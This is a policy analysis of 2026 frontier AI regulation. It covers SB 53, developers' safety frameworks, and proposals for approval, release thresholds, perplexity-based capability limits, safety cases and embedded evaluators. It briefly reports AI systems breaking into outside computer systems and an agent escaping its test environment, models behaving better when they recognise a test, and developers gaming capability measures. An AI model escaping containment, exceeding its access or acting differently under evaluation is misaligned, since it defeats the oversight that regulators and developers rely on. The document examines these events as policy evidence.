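Since the framework is the standard that applies in practice, levelling down would show up as developers loosening their frameworks. Developers have dropped at least one important commitment. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The company argued that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on. The new version did strengthen disclosure, with a promise of regular public reports on risk.

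The timing fits the idea that developers withdraw promises once a court can enforce them. But Anthropic's stated reason was competition, which would have applied without SB 53, and one company's revision isn't enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations. The law did affect how the change could happen, because covered companies must publish a revised framework and justify it.

OpenAI reports a change in the other direction. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, says the company began monitoring everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. He doesn't give the pass mark. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but it doesn't require a model to pass a test.

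Official records will provide little conclusive evidence for some time. California's first public summary of serious incidents isn't due until January 2027, and it will combine the companies' reports without naming any company. Illinois's audits start in 2028.

### Doing more than the law asks

Leading developers do some things that no state law requires, and Gadinis gives several examples from 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a method that defeated all its safeguards, and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models at four companies. In April, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group working on cyber defence.

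Under SB 53, these companies could have done their own tests and published a summary. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law appears to allow them to use none. Developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practice in what they disclose.

This is over-compliance, but it doesn't show that the law is working, because developers were already publishing frameworks and inviting outside testers before January 2026. They may do so to reassure business customers, to discourage stricter laws, or because their staff are worried. Anthropic's April decision cost it sales, at least for a while, so it's harder to dismiss as publicity than a long report.

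Voluntary safety efforts can also miss problems. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that models from several developers, including OpenAI, got into outside computer systems during testing in 2026. After such incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

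SB 53 already requires developers to report incidents, but it defines them narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model or from someone tampering with or stealing it. It also covers catastrophes, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's database and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it.

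### How far apart the companies are

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading companies. The December 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful starting point.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
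| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | D or D− |

The grades form two groups with a wide gap between them, and no company got an A or a B. The American companies in the lower group should improve if SB 53 works as its supporters hope, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should fall towards their level if it causes levelling down. The Chinese companies could serve as a rough comparison group, though they differ from the American ones in much more than their legal duties.

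The experts' grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes more may score better without being any safer. Because SB 53 requires companies to publish more, a rise in the lower group's grades after January 2026 would be weak evidence of better safety unless results such as resistance to misuse also improved.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). Lehane describes one request that would close part of the gap in incident reporting. If a model under development broke through another organisation's security and reached confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

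On 9 September Lehane went further and called for mandatory national regulation before Congress adjourned. He wrote that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He wanted these replaced with common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reporting, applied only to the few well-resourced companies with the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and said that OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

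This can be read as a request for a minimum standard that the industry needs. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses ground to a rival that doesn't, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. A common rule would let both do the extra testing without falling behind the other, much as minimums for both companies helped in Laufer and colleagues' model. The Safety Index also suggests that some large companies are well behind the leaders on safety.

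The Next Web is more critical. It argues that well-funded developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would create "a compliance floor that a large company steps over" while a smaller one has to build a department to reach it. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits and reports cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $10 billion. But Lehane would exempt start-ups and small developers, so the burden would fall on medium-sized rivals, and 0.4 percent of revenue is unlikely to drive one out of business.

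OpenAI also had commercial reasons to look responsible, since both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public, as The Star notes.

The two readings are compatible. A minimum standard that OpenAI already meets requires almost no extra work from it and could still force a careless rival to improve. The public would gain from that whatever OpenAI's motives were. But the standard wouldn't make OpenAI safer unless it included something OpenAI doesn't yet do, or would rather not do. Lehane comes closest to proposing this when he says governments should set shared safety thresholds for when development must slow or stop, even if that means slower progress. He doesn't say where those thresholds should be.

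## Proposals for AI approval and how each sets its bar

None of the laws in force specifies how safe a frontier model must be, and neither do most proposals to go further. The proposals differ mainly in where the bar would come from and who could change it.

| Proposal | Where the bar sits | Who could move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA-style approval | No level proposed | The regulator |
| Aircraft-style certification | A list of requirements for each model | The regulator, while the model trains |
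| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Congress, and judges who interpret "imminent" |
| Amodei's speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Congress |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A score for predicting text, with no number yet | The developers, by agreement |
| AI safety cases | Whatever risk the reviewer accepts | The reviewer |

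### Approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton's October call for FDA-style approval revived an idea that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, had put to Congress in 2023. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined how well the comparison with drugs holds up.

Drug approval depends on the product staying the same. The molecule in the pharmacy is the one the company tested, so the regulator can learn about a single product from the experiences of thousands of patients. But a developer can train an AI model further after release, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it do things nobody tested. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Developers would need approvals constantly if every change counted, but if none did, a developer could win approval for a weak model and then make it much more capable.

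Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for harm. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how often a new drug will cause it. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes from AI, and testers can only try scenarios they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use.

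Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles to approval are perhaps the lack of established warning signs and the difficulty of enforcement. An AI regulator with all the FDA's powers would struggle to decide what evidence is enough. It would probably have to accept whatever tests existed, and developers could then design their systems to pass those tests. But Carpenter and Ezell don't think approval is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and review before sale came decades later, as testing methods improved.

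They also give a reason for companies to exceed the minimum. Drug companies earn most of their profit from their newest products, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply for approval. AI developers would apply much more often, which should strengthen this incentive. Whether the public benefited would depend on what impressed the regulator.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more detailed scheme, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow and let the regulator verify its security. During training, the regulator would write requirements specific to that model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator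 would check the results and then state how the developer could deploy the model.

Writing a new list for each model would keep the bar from going out of date. But the regulator would write it after the developer had committed more than $100 million to training, so neither side would know the bar when the money was spent. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that hasn't committed to a standard keeps asking for more evidence, and companies abandon more products. A regulator under political pressure might instead write an easy list. Because the developer plans its own experiments, it might also design the model to pass them. *Certified Safe* treats writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments as major unsolved problems.

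*Certified Safe* supports the FAA's approach by citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, because the airlines were foreign. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate approval work to AI companies in the same way.

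### Delay, politics and incumbents

Castro's warning that approval would slow innovation is stronger for AI than for drugs, because AI models go out of date much faster. Congress gave the FDA 60 days to block a new drug in 1938 and 180 days in 1962, but a successful drug may then sell for decades. If a developer finished a better model every four months, at least one newer model would always be waiting for approval under a 180-day review, compared with a quarter of the time under a 30-day review.

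The tests would go out of date too. A task that only the most dangerous models can do this year may be easy for every model next year. NHTSA took 11 years to act on the petition for stronger trailer guards, and an AI regulator that slow would be applying a bar set for models no longer in use.

Castro's worry about political favour already arises without an approval law, as it did with the government's action against Anthropic in June. LawAI argues that federal legislation is urgently needed because licensing has abruptly arrived in practice. A public standard would at least let a developer show that officials had treated it unfairly.

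Other opponents see a plan to protect the largest companies. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford a review, so an approval rule with a high threshold wouldn't exclude many rivals. It could be much harder on businesses that adapt other companies' models. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, these businesses often lack the expertise and access to test a model they didn't build.

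Some libertarian critics would rely on lawsuits and companies' own rules instead of approval. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have those alongside approval. They also point out that European drug regulators used to be more lenient than the FDA but moved towards its standards, which offers some reassurance about a race to the bottom between countries. Governments may be less willing to adopt another country's stricter standards for AI, because it matters far more to their armed forces than a new drug does.

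### A threshold for blocking a release

Anthropic has proposed numerical thresholds for blocking an AI model. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for.

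Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically. An evaluator who found a risk of this kind would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. This reverses the burden of proof in drug approval, because under this bill a model would stay on the market if the evidence about it were unclear, while a drug in that position stays off.

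Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the bill's threshold lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, answers that setting a threshold for intervention doesn't mean accepting smaller harms. He thinks a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, but warns that regulated companies tend to propose a standard they already meet.

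The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to be "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose a model could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus, but the work would take a year. A judge might find the risk serious but not yet imminent. If the developer had released the model for download, nobody could recall the copies a year later.

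A threshold based on the size of a disaster can also give odd results. A model with a 2 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths would cause 20 on average, while a model almost certain to cause 40 deaths would average nearly 40. Yet only the first could meet the threshold. Anthropic hasn't published the full draft, so outsiders can't tell how likely a disaster would have to be to meet the threshold.

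Anthropic had asked for more in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a power to act against any "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Anthropic says the bill represents its June proposals, but the bill requires an imminent risk, which is harder to prove than a significant one.

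Most developers would presumably clear this bar easily, so it would force few of them to improve. It might not lead the better ones to lower their standards, because the government wouldn't be approving their models and customers would have no certificate to rely on. A greater danger is that Congress would replace stricter rules with it, since the draft would override some state AI laws. The evaluators might also be too lenient, because developers could pay them. The fee couldn't depend on the results, but an evaluator might still worry about getting the next contract.

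A separate Senate bill has stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, according to a report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

### Requirements that rise with capability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

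The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a developer finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would let it use each model in its research for 106 days before the next one arrived. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave 30 to 60 days.

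Neely's warning about companies proposing a bar they already clear doesn't apply here, because Anthropic would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now. But a fixed wait doesn't reward better testing, since a careful developer would wait as long as a careless one, and a developer could do very little in that time. If the rule applied only to large advances, developers might also engage in a form of bunching by splitting a large advance into smaller steps, each just below the size that triggers the wait.

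Amodei thinks competition can raise standards as well as lower them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the simple model, this raises b, the reward for each unit of effort. He offers only his own experience as evidence, but competition for staff is a plausible reason for a developer to exceed a legal minimum. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

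OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something closer to a graded requirement. Developers would agree on a limit to how capable their models could become. Once they showed that they had adequate safeguards, they could pass that limit and would then face a higher one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

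Under this plan, bunching at the limit would be the intended result, because a capability limit is meant to make developers stop there until they can control more capable systems. The plan also avoids the ratchet effect in the sewage rules, where good results bring a stricter limit. Here, better safety methods would loosen the limit, so developers would have a commercial reason to invest in them, but also a reason to exaggerate how well the methods work.

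The plan could help a cautious developer keep pace with its rivals. According to Constantin, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and says this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The limits need a measure of capability, and OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gives the next token in the text a probability of 1/2 and the one after that 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/16, the same as if it had given each token 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that on average it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

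Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In the example this is 1.39, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before the later training that makes it useful. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pachocki also published the company's scores on a set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

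| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Perplexity, assuming natural logarithms | What it corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

The scores have begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 33 months at the old rate but less than five at the new one, which would leave little time to agree on a limit.

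Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.56, and it appears far more capable. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this. But each company also measures its models on its own code, so a common limit would need a common text that nobody could train on.

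In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction, and could do this by switching to longer tokens or by leaving text that resembles the test out of pretraining and adding it later.

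Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference came from later training, which Kaplan warns may be a more dangerous way to make progress. If he is right, the cap would cause a harmful kind of designing to the test, in which developers meet the cap by changing how they make their models more capable.

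In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall (the uncertainty range is 35 to 75 percent). A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to the leading companies' private models, and a cap would give those companies more reason to find other ways to improve.

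Perplexity does have an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws. A METR employee whose comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. If such an advance kept a model under 10²⁶ operations, the model would fall outside SB 53, but its lower loss would still count towards a perplexity limit.

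Neither measure shows whether a model is safe. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) favours testing what a model does in an isolated environment, including whether it stays within its permissions. Pachocki's proposal combines perplexity with other measurements and would make developers wait at the limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. The plan's safety depends more on that milestone than on the perplexity score, and someone other than the waiting developers would need to judge whether they had reached it.

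### Safety cases for AI

A goal-based duty would require each developer to present a safety case for its model, as British operators do for their oil platforms, instead of holding every model to a single number. Pachocki wants developers to agree, by the time the next generation of models is in use, on how to look for weaknesses in those models' safety cases.

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer might show that the model refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and that the company quickly bans anyone who keeps asking. A reviewer could challenge either point. Britain's AI Security Institute did something similar when it found a method that defeated all of GPT-5.5's safeguards. A fixed test would have missed that weakness unless it included that method.

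The reviewer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and using the British approach requires estimating how likely the harm is. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. With a value of £2 million per life and a disproportion factor of 5, the most the developer would have to spend is £100 billion multiplied by the probability of the attack.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Average deaths prevented per year | Most the developer must spend per year |
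| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | £1 million |

If Carpenter and Ezell are right, nobody can say which estimate is more accurate, and the developer would argue for the lower one. Safety cases could also create a minimum standard by accident. Once a reviewer accepts one developer's safety case, other developers could copy its structure and evidence, much as English builders relied on Approved Document B.

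### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator can't review a model, or raise a bar that has become too low, without knowing what developers are doing. Getting this information is difficult even in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

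In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more here than in most industries because a report published three months late may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

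Evaluators who spend months inside a company are harder to impress with a well-prepared test. They can ask staff about their worries and see which problems the company chose not to fix. INPO's inspectors worked in a similar way at nuclear plants. INPO found, however, that people were more open when it kept its reports from the rest of the industry. Public reports on AI could make staff more guarded, although such reports also let outsiders put pressure on the company.

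The comparison with bank examiners makes Anthropic's arrangement sound stronger than it is. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and bank regulators have legal powers that METR lacks. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside every frontier developer, which would remove that weakness.

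Neither company's arrangement sets a bar. The evaluators report what they find, and readers must judge whether the findings are good enough. The reports could still provide evidence for periodic review. METR works inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to compare them if its agreements allow.

### Legal protection for developers

A minimum standard is more likely to become a target if meeting it protects a company from lawsuits. SB 813 doesn't give developers that protection. TechSpot's account of Anthropic's draft doesn't mention a shield against private lawsuits either. But the draft would override some state AI laws, which would give developers similar protection if those included laws that let victims sue.

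An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would explicitly shield frontier developers from liability when their AI kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, even if the AI helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon. As Fortune (2026) describes the bill, victims could still sue a developer whose model seriously injured 99 people, but a developer whose model seriously injured 100 would be protected. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

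SB 3444's liability protection would make little difference to a small developer, because a catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway. A company as large as OpenAI could pay damages of several billion dollars, so fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason to do more than the law requires. The bill would remove that reason for the worst accidents but not for smaller ones.
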